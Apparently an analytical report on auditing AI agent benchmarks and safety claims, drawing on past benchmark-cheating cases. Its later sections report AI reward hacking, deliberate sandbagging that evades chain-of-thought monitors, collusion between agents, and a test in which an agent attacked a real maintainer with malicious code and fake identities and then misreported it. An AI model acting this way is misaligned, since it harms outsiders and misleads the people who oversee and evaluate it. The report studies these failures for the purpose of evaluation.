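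The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

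The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An audit without agreed rules may resolve few disagreements, as DEC found in its dispute with IBM. The new auditors could help draft the standards in January, but they would then be judging controls they had helped design.

These will also be internal standards, so the six companies may adopt six different ones. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should monitor models' alignment and keep the models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems. An auditor could approve such controls without looking at the company's benchmark scores, so buyers can't assume that an audit covered those scores.

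The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define the qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements, but her description is easy to check against the accord. She also warns that a favourable report can mislead customers if the major risks lay outside the auditor's assignment.

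### Registering or licensing evaluators

Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its most advanced models (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

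*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates attacked the draft, mostly over how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

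The draft's rule on payment matches the first condition of Clause 9, but the draft has no equivalent of the TPC's certification. Registration identifies the evaluators to the government, whereas a licence would also require somebody to check that they are competent and independent. Without that check, a company could pick the least demanding evaluator on the register.

There are reasonable arguments against licences. Few organisations can evaluate leading models today, and a slow or expensive procedure could leave the work to a handful of them. A government could also refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The requirements might also soon be out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

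This last objection applies much more to rules about methods than to rules about money. A required list of tests might be useless in five years, but a ban on holding equity in the company will still mean the same thing. A licence could start by restricting conflicts of interest and requiring evidence of relevant experience, and leave the methods to the evaluators. A government need not run the scheme, since the TPC's members were the vendors. But they were dozens of competing companies, and a council of six AI developers might find it easier to agree on lenient auditors.

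### How many trajectories to check

A large benchmark can produce thousands of trajectories, some of them hundreds of steps long. An auditor can find out whether something is badly wrong without reading them all.

Suppose 5% of passing attempts are invalid, for instance because the agent copied a published fix. The chance that 59 randomly chosen passing attempts are all valid is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. An auditor who checks 59 therefore has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid attempt, provided the auditor recognises it.

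An auditor who recognises only half of the invalid attempts would have a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59, and would need to sample 119 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of passing attempts that are invalid | Auditor recognises all of them | Auditor recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
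| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 63% | 4 | 8 |

The last row uses the share of copied fixes that Cursor found among Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro. An auditor who read eight of those trajectories would almost certainly have noticed the problem. Rare cheating takes far more work to find, and reviewers can fail to recognize it. In *ImpossibleBench*, some monitoring models caught only 42% of the shortcuts in larger programming projects. At that rate, an auditor would need to read 142 attempts to detect a 5% share of cheating.

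The figures in the table apply when the auditor samples from a very large number of attempts. If an agent passed 300 tasks and 15 of those passes were invalid, a sample of 54 would be enough. In the invented benchmark of 100 repairs, the agent passed 62. If three of those passes were invalid, the auditor would have to check 39 and might as well read all 62.

An auditor who checks 59 attempts would probably find an invalid one if 5% or more were invalid, but could miss a smaller share. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, 15 invalid passes would add three points to the score, enough to put an agent ahead of a slightly better one. When scores are close, the auditor would need to rule out a share above 1%, which would mean reading most of the passing attempts.

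Finding one or more invalid attempts also leaves the true share uncertain. If three of the 59 were invalid, the share among all passing attempts could plausibly be between 1% and 14%. The auditor should then read more attempts before anyone corrects the score. The auditor should also look for a common cause, since one fault in the harness or grader may have affected many tasks.

The sample must also be random, and the developer must not know it in advance. The developer could give the auditor a hash of the complete set of logs before the auditor draws the sample, so that any later change to the logs would show. An AI monitor could read every trajectory and flag the suspicious ones, and people could then check those and a random sample of the rest. If a person needed 20 minutes for each trajectory, a sample of 59 would take about 20 hours.

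## Challenges, penalties and advertising claims

TPC members can challenge a published result, because an auditor can miss a fault. Vendors can also quote a sound result in a misleading advertisement, so since 1991 the TPC has had a Fair Use policy governing what they may claim about their results.

### From a challenge to a withdrawn result

When vendors published the first TPC-A results in 1990, the TPC had no way to settle complaints about them. Shanley recalls that over 1990 and 1991 the TPC gave that job to its Technical Advisory Board, which until then had only offered advice.

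The TPC's policies (2024) describe the current procedure. A member company that finds a breach of the rules in another vendor's result sends its objection to that vendor, which normally has seven days to answer in writing. If the answer doesn't satisfy the challenger, the case goes to a board of seven representatives of member companies. The board hears both sides and makes a recommendation to the Council, where the members vote. If the Council hasn't voted by the end of its second general meeting after the challenge, the result stands.

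A TPC result is non-compliant if its breaches together change the speed or price-performance by more than 2%. Some breaches make a result non-compliant however small their effect, including a benchmark special, a failure to meet the audit rules, or a fault that would make the database process a real business's work incorrectly. The TPC withdraws a non-compliant result immediately, unless the only problem is its price or availability date. If the deviation is smaller, the vendor keeps the result but has 30 days to add a note that explains the breach and estimates its effect.

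The procedure has weaknesses. Board members may vote even when their own company is a party to the dispute. A vendor can withdraw a challenged result before the Council rules on it. The TPC keeps its discussions confidential, so customers may see that a result has been removed without learning exactly what was wrong with it.

Companies can resubmit withdrawn benchmark results. In 2000, Microsoft and Compaq took first and second place on TPC-C with clusters of 12 and 8 servers, the first time a Microsoft database had led that ranking. *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2000) reports that the results were withdrawn after a challenge and that Microsoft resubmitted them that July.

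TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, a presentation on TPC-D, describes a 60-day period in which members can challenge a new result while vendors advertise it. Under the current policies, members who miss the review period generally can't raise new technical objections. This protects vendors from endless disputes, but it would work badly for agent evaluations, because somebody might discover only months later that an agent had copied its answers, especially if the developer had withheld the trajectories.

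### Fair Use and an Oracle advertisement

By the spring of 1991, several companies were running aggressive campaigns around their TPC scores, often with claims that went well beyond the results. The Fair Use policy that followed calls for fidelity, candour and due diligence. In its current form, it requires a claim to be true, to carry a date and a link to the result, and to be verifiable from public information by someone who knows the subject but isn't an expert.

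The TPC considers estimates unverifiable by nature, so a vendor may not advertise one even if it later proves too low.

Oracle broke this rule in 2009, when it was about to buy the computer maker Sun. From 27 August it ran advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* claiming "Sun + Oracle is Faster" in a comparison with an IBM TPC-C result. Oracle promised to release the figures on 14 October. IBM complained, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*. The fine in the headline is apparently in Australian dollars.

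TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), a press release of 29 September, announced a reprimand, a fine and an order to stop running an advertisement that made a benchmark claim. Oracle had no TPC result when the advertisement appeared, so the council did not have to decide whose system was faster. eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) put the fine at $10,000.

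Oracle's claim about speed proved correct. TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009), dated 3 November, gives a score of 7,646,486.7 tpmC. Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009), which quotes InformationWeek, puts IBM's result at about 6 million, so Oracle's was about a quarter higher. The TPC had fined Oracle for advertising a comparison that readers could not check.

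The fine probably did Oracle little harm, since the system in its later result cost $18.1 million, about 1,800 times as much. The press release was probably the heavier penalty, because IBM's salespeople could show it to customers. Fines were also rare. According to the Slashdot post, the previous one was $5,000 against Microsoft in 2005. Under today's policies, fines range from $500 to $2,000, or from $1,000 to $10,000 for a member with a major Fair Use violation in the past four years. In the worst cases, the TPC can also start proceedings to expel a member.

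Shanley thought the policy had largely stopped companies from claiming TPC results they did not have, but he conceded that many journalists and users wanted the TPC to do more. Oracle's advertising continued to cause disputes. In April 2012, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body recommended that Oracle drop several price and performance claims that IBM had challenged (BBB National Programs, *NAD Recommends Oracle Discontinue Certain Comparative Pricing Claims Against IBM*, 2012). Later that year, the same body reviewed an advertisement that offered $10 million if an Oracle server was not five times faster than IBM's, but Oracle had already dropped it (BBB National Programs, *NAD Determines Oracle Acted Properly in Discontinuing Performance Claim*, 2012).

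The rules of SPEC (2023) suggest how to make a fair claim about an agent. A company that claims the best score must name its source, give the date it checked, and state the basis of the comparison. It may not treat scores from different major versions of a benchmark as equivalent, but it need not correct a dated claim when somebody later beats the score. An agent developer could write, for example, "highest single-attempt score with the standard harness as of 1 December". News reports that compared GPT-6 Astra's adapter score with an older model's standard score would break such a rule, because the two scores had no common basis.

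### The Galaxy S4 in court

A benchmark organisation can fine its members but can't compensate customers, so a buyer who feels misled has to sue, as Daniel Norcia did over Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone.

In July 2013, a member of the Beyond3D forum alleged that the graphics chip in Samsung's Galaxy S 4 ran at full speed only in certain benchmarks. Klug and Lal Shimpi confirmed this for the international version in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* (2013). The chip ran at 532 MHz in three benchmark apps but at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games. One of the three apps, GLBenchmark 2.5.1, had the same low-level tests as a newer program, GFXBench 2.7.0, which did not trigger the higher speed. The phone drew 14% more triangles per second in the older program (43.2 million, compared with 37.9 million). The reviewers also found a list of benchmark names in the phone's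 software, along with the word "BenchmarkBooster".

Samsung replied the next day that it had not intended to improve benchmark results, and that other apps, such as its browser and camera, could also use the higher speed. Lal Shimpi and Klug (2013) checked the claim about other apps in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* and found that the browser, photo gallery and video player never went above 266 MHz. The camera reached 532 MHz, but never for more than a second.

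Norcia bought his phone in May 2013 and sued early the next year. In the August 2015 *Order re Defendants' Motions to Stay and Dismiss*, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Norcia's claim that Samsung had made false statements about the phone's benchmark performance. Samsung had only programmed the phone, and reviewers had published the scores. But Donato let Norcia argue that Samsung should have told buyers about the programming.

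Samsung answered that it was legally required to disclose only safety defects, and that anyone could have found the relevant code. Donato rejected both arguments. He thought an ordinary buyer could not easily find or understand such code. Samsung repeated the safety argument, and Donato rejected it again in the court's October 2018 *Order re Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, because speed and performance are central to what a smartphone does. By then Norcia had narrowed his case to a single claim of unfair business practice under California law.

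The parties settled before that claim went to trial, so the court never decided whether Samsung had broken the law. Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019) reported a $13.4 million settlement that would pay about $10 to anyone who had ever owned the phone. According to the court's *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Award* (2021), the final terms were much narrower. Samsung paid $2.8 million in cash. The other $10.6 million was an expert's valuation of Samsung's promise to change its conduct, which Donato refused to count.

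Only people who had bought the 16 GB model in California between April and July 2013 could claim. Of about 367,000 such buyers, 7,468 claimed up to $10 each, so buyers received at most $74,680 in total. Their lawyers received $840,000 in fees. After expenses and a $3,000 award to Norcia, at least $1.6 million remained for a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley. For three years, Samsung also had to make its supplier confirm that new phones contained no software that detected benchmarks and raised the phones' scores.

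An agent developer could be in a weaker legal position than Samsung. The false-statement claim against Samsung failed because other people had published the scores, but a developer that announces its own score has plainly made a statement. A customer might also argue that only the developer knew about discarded runs or answers stored in the agent harness, much as Norcia argued about the phone's code. The harm would still be hard to price. The parties in the Samsung case arrived at $10 by taking half the cost of a $20 processor, but it is harder to say what three extra points on a coding benchmark are worth to a customer.

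### How long corrections took

Reviewers took about three months to expose Samsung's practice, and the courts took another eight years to approve a remedy. In the other cases, the delay ranged from one month to about two years.

In June 2020, Nvidia announced that its computers had "shattered" TPCx-BB, a TPC test of large-scale data analysis, by running one version 37 times as fast as the previous record. Nvidia had not submitted official results. According to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021), the TPC accused Nvidia in January 2021 of altering the test and breaking the Fair Use policy. Nvidia denied wrongdoing but said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

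| Case | Claim or product appeared | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's advertisement | August 2009 | TPC announced a fine in September 2009 | One month |
| Samsung's Galaxy S4 | April 2013 | Reviewers exposed the boost in July 2013 | Three months |
| Nvidia's TPCx-BB figures | June 2020 | TPC accused Nvidia in January 2021 | Seven months |
| Oracle's discrete transactions | 1992 | Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994 | About two years |
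| Samsung's Galaxy S4 | April 2013 | Court approved the settlement in July 2021 | Eight years |

SPEC likewise added its notes on Intel's compiler optimisation about two years after the first compiler version that contained it.

The TPC could act quickly on Oracle's advertisement because it only had to check whether its own files contained a result. Disputes over how a product works took much longer. Agent benchmarks could adopt a rule that is similarly quick to check by requiring a disclosure report and trajectories with every advertised score. Anyone could then see immediately if a report was missing, even if fully reviewing the score took months.

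Quick corrections matter more for agents because developers replace them so often. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. A correction that took seven months, as in Nvidia's case, would have come after most customers had stopped using the model. Even the TPC's 60-day review would have lasted about as long as GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's leading model.

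### Licences that forbid publication

Reviewers could expose Samsung because they were free to publish their measurements. Database customers often lacked that freedom because of licence terms that vendors adopted after the academic benchmark of 1983. These terms became known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, one of the benchmark's creators. A typical clause lets a customer test the database but requires the vendor's permission to publish the results.

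A dispute between two database companies showed what such clauses had kept out of public view. In November 2021, Databricks announced an audited record on TPC-DS, a benchmark for analysing large datasets. It also publicised a comparison by researchers in Barcelona in which its rival Snowflake did much worse. Snowflake's founders replied in a blog post with their own test, which ran in less than half the time the researchers had reported for Snowflake but had not been submitted to the TPC for audit. Databricks then objected that Snowflake had used a pre-made copy of the test data, and that the work took much longer with freshly loaded data.

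The audit covered only Databricks' own result, so it could not settle the comparison with Snowflake. Neither figure for Snowflake was an official TPC result. Under current TPC policies, anyone who publishes work derived from a TPC benchmark must state that it isn't comparable with official results, and may not use the benchmark's official units. If Snowflake had published an audited result, readers could at least have compared two tests run under the same rules.

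Databricks removed the DeWitt clause from its own terms that same month. It risked little because it had just set a record, but the change also let customers check its claims. A similar clause in the terms of an AI service would do more damage than it did in databases. Cursor tested other companies' models and discovered that agents had copied published fixes, and Epoch found the lower FrontierMath score for o3 by testing the version on sale. If a developer could forbid the publication of such results, readers would have only the developer's own figures.

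### Terminal-Bench's penalties

After the incidents with OB-1, Pilot and ForgeCode, Terminal-Bench announced a stricter policy for its Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Developers must submit the trajectory of every attempt that passed. An AI judge checks each one for reward hacking, and any attempt that fails scores zero. Developers can dispute the judge's findings. If a developer itself cheated, Terminal-Bench immediately removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether that developer may submit again.

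At the TPC, a dispute starts when a rival notices a problem, and the result normally stays published until the members vote. The Terminal-Bench team looks for reward hacking without waiting for a complaint and removes cheating submissions before any hearing. This is faster and keeps competitors from judging one another. But the same team investigates, decides and handles requests to resubmit, and its announcement mentions no outside body to hear appeals. A small company wrongly accused of cheating could lose customers before it had a chance to explain.

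The TPC and Terminal-Bench also treat a partly invalid score differently. The agent in the invented benchmark passed 62 of 100 tasks. If two of those passes were copied fixes, the score would fall to 60. That change exceeds the TPC's 2% threshold, so the developer would lose the entire result under the TPC's rules, while Terminal-Bench would publish the score of 60. Terminal-Bench's approach seems fairer for reward hacking, since the developer may not have known about it and the other 60 repairs are still valid.

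Giving a copied solution a zero is a weak deterrent, however. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task honestly and would certainly pass by copying a fix. Copying raises its expected score as long as the judge catches fewer than 40% of the copies. If the agent has no chance of solving the task honestly, copying raises its expected score even if the judge catches nearly every copy. A developer that noticed its agent copying fixes would have little reason to stop it, unless Terminal-Bench treated deliberate neglect as cheating and removed the submission.

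Terminal-Bench also plans to publish the judge so that developers can check their agents before they submit and find shortcuts they had missed. But a dishonest developer could keep adjusting its agent until the judge no longer detected the shortcuts, so Terminal-Bench should keep a second judge private or have people read a random sample. The policy requires only the trajectories of passing attempts, so it would not reveal how many complete runs a developer had discarded.

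### Laws on false or missing claims

Governments can impose far larger penalties than benchmark operators can, but the new AI laws mostly cover what developers tell regulators or say about severe risks. They do little about ordinary capability scores.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is answering a Commission request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that sent the Commission a false evaluation report could face such a fine. The article does not specifically penalise an inflated coding score in an advertisement.

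California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws could cover a false claim that an agent had failed a test of dangerous abilities, but normally not a false claim that it had repaired 62 out of 100 programs.

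General consumer law is more useful for capability claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. The commission's order required the company to have reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy. The same principle would apply to an agent developer that advertised a success rate it could not support.

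No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these laws to an agent's benchmark score so far. The European and state laws are new, and a case about a score would be hard to prove. A regulator would have to show that the claim was false or lacked support, which it could hardly do without the trajectories and a record of every run. Rules requiring developers to keep those records would therefore make existing consumer law easier to enforce, even without a law specifically about benchmarks.

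## Safety claims, where a low score can favour the developer

Rivals' challenges, TPC fines and consumer law mostly deal with scores that are too high. When a developer wants to show that its agent is safe, a low score helps its case, and customers and rivals have little reason to complain that the agent should have scored higher.

### Can, cannot and will not

Suppose a developer claims that its agent can repair programs, cannot break into a well-defended company network, and will not attack computers without permission. One valid success shows that the agent can repair a program, but measuring how often it succeeds takes many tasks. No single run can prove the other two claims, which are about what the agent cannot or will not do. The agent may fail to break in because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it too little time or a bad prompt.

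"Cannot" and "will not" claims also need different tests. A tester challenging "cannot" should help the agent as much as a determined criminal would, while a tester challenging "will not" should put the agent in a realistic situation where misconduct would be useful and then leave it alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers finding out whether a model will misbehave a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

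### Zero failures in 300 runs

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, the agent would misbehave about 10,000 times if customers used it a million times. The upper limit after n clean runs is about 3 ÷ n, so the tester would need about three million clean runs to bring it down to one in a million.

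*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) reports a real result of this kind. The researchers gave eight models simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 300 runs, but these were 100 scenarios run three times each. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. If all 300 runs were independent, the upper limit would be 1%. The right limit is probably between the two.

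Neither limit applies to customers' use unless the scenarios resemble it. The researchers chose scenarios that gave the model a reason to attack an outsider. Most ordinary work gives it no such reason, so the rate in real use could be far below 1%. The rate could also be higher in some kind of work the scenarios left out, or if the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

### Rules that guard against the wrong error

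SPEC wrote its run rules for vendors who want high scores, so most of the rules prevent inflated scores. Applying the same rules to tests of a dangerous ability would help a developer understate it.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. A test with one attempt will record a failure 95% of the time. If the tester makes three attempts and reports the median outcome, as SPEC does with running times, the agent will look harmless more than 99% of the time, because it would have to succeed in at least two of the three. A criminal who uses the agent for 59 attempts has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Counting the best of many attempts would exaggerate a coding score, but it is a sensible measure when a single success is enough to cause harm.

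| Rule for a performance claim | Rule for a claim that an agent cannot do harm |
|---|---|
| Report the median of several runs | Report the best of many attempts, and how many there were |
| Use the same settings for every task | Choose the best settings for each task |
| Allow no hints about particular tasks | Allow the expert hints an attacker could supply |
| Test the product customers can buy | Also test it with its safeguards switched off |
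| Fix a limit on time and cost | Raise the limit until the score stops rising |

These reversed rules would spoil a test of whether an agent will misbehave, because a special prompt might make misconduct more or less likely. For that test, the tester needs to run the product as customers use it, many times and in realistic conditions, and count every failure.

### Testers who try too little

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used the equivalent of only eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over its starting point. Their methods included repeated attempts, better prompts and further training on the model's own successes. A developer that tested the agent without these improvements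 would have reported its test accurately and still underestimated what an attacker could get from the model.

Testers can also hold a model back by accident. In the UK AISI exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that in 153 of 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the exercise ended. It tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think the figure could have been higher in longer tests.

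Refusals cause a similar problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a search for sabotage in four models that worked on AI research tasks. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do safety research. A refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had agreed. In a test of dangerous abilities, a tester who counts a refusal as a failure mistakes unwillingness for inability. Anyone who later finds a way around the refusal may be able to use the model's full ability.

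### Models that fail on purpose

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 found a document warning that a model might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry. In its reasoning, o3 decided to answer some questions wrongly to stay under the threshold. The researchers had planted the document, so the case shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but not how often it would do so without such a warning.

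*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team at UK AISI prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably, partly because a strong model can convincingly imitate a weak one. Asking the models to try harder did not work reliably either.

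Further training worked much better. The underperforming models consistently recovered their full performance after the auditors trained them on a single correct demonstration of the task. Some honest models improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor assessing a dangerous-capability claim doesn't need to settle that question, though. If a little training makes the model more dangerous, the higher score is the better guide to the risk, whatever the reason for the lower one. But one team had trained these models to underperform, and a model that started underperforming without such training might be harder to correct. An outside auditor also needs permission to train the model, which few developers give.

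Reading the model's reasoning is an incomplete substitute. In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) asked models to underperform without letting a monitor notice. When the models did underperform, the monitor read their written reasoning and missed it in 16% to 36% of cases. Both the models and the monitors have improved since.

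### Volkswagen on the road

The best-known hardware case of a falsified low reading is Volkswagen's. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

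Outsiders could check Volkswagen's cars because the company controlled neither the roads nor the instruments. Agents are harder to check this way, because developers hold most records of real use and testers can't deliberately let an agent attack real companies to see whether it would. In July 2026, a test in Britain came close to allowing such an attack by accident.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

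UK AISI was running exercises in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure their full abilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, both normal steps at the time.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

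XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts the worst run, in which Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target network got software from GitHub, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious code change and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and tried to put the malicious code back in, but the maintainer never accepted it.

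On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no evidence of real harm. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and it conceded that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

UK AISI also accepted that its own set-up had contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route to the solution. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people, either. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

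One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This is a security problem and also a statistical one, because a tester can't treat runs as independent if one can influence another. The calculation for 300 clean runs then no longer applies.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real maintainer because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. They went back to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program invented the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

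Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 such pieces of evidence in its summary. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the situation. After about four pieces of evidence, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking when it went back to work. Five of the six other models compared showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some it nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. A safety test that only asked questions would therefore have made several of these models look safer than they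 were.

When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help finish a task, but they lacked the training records to confirm it.

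Anthropic had used the models' beliefs as a defence in earlier cases, when Claude models got into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that this defence needs more care when a model's reasoning is motivated. The replays support that objection, at least for Mythos 5. A belief that a model holds despite 16 pieces of contrary evidence is a poor excuse, and an auditor should check whether the evidence supported the model's belief.

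### Eight models in 100 scenarios

The institute built the 100 simulated scenarios, in which Opus 5.5 had its 300 clean runs, to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
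|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
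| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the two results support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, for example if it could not create an account. Its score is better evidence that it could not carry out the attack in these conditions than that it would choose not to, and a more capable successor might not meet the same obstacles. OpenAI's two later models attacked more often. The evidence for why models held back comes from their own reasoning, which may be unreliable, and the researchers treat it only as a rough indication.

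Opus 5.5's result is better evidence of restraint, but the possibility of a safety test came up far more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models than in runs of Mythos 5, where it came up in only 2%.

### Where the two accounts differ

Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses on 23 October. They agree on the main facts, including the nine runs out of 43, which also appear in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). They also agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models did much better.

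They disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, whereas the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious only because they recognised a test. The institute's doubt seems justified, because nobody has yet shown that the newer models behave equally well when they don't suspect a test, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more favourable explanation.

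Anthropic's emphasis also changed between August and October. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said there was a need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely, which put the focus on the testers. By October, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

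The two analyses are not fully independent, because the organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Each also had something to defend, since the institute had designed the faulty test and Anthropic had trained the model. The institute has given the transcripts to METR for a separate review.

### When training hides the evidence

The institute's researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, as most auditors of agents would. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described how training can spoil that evidence. In one training run, the company accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2%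 to 36.4%.

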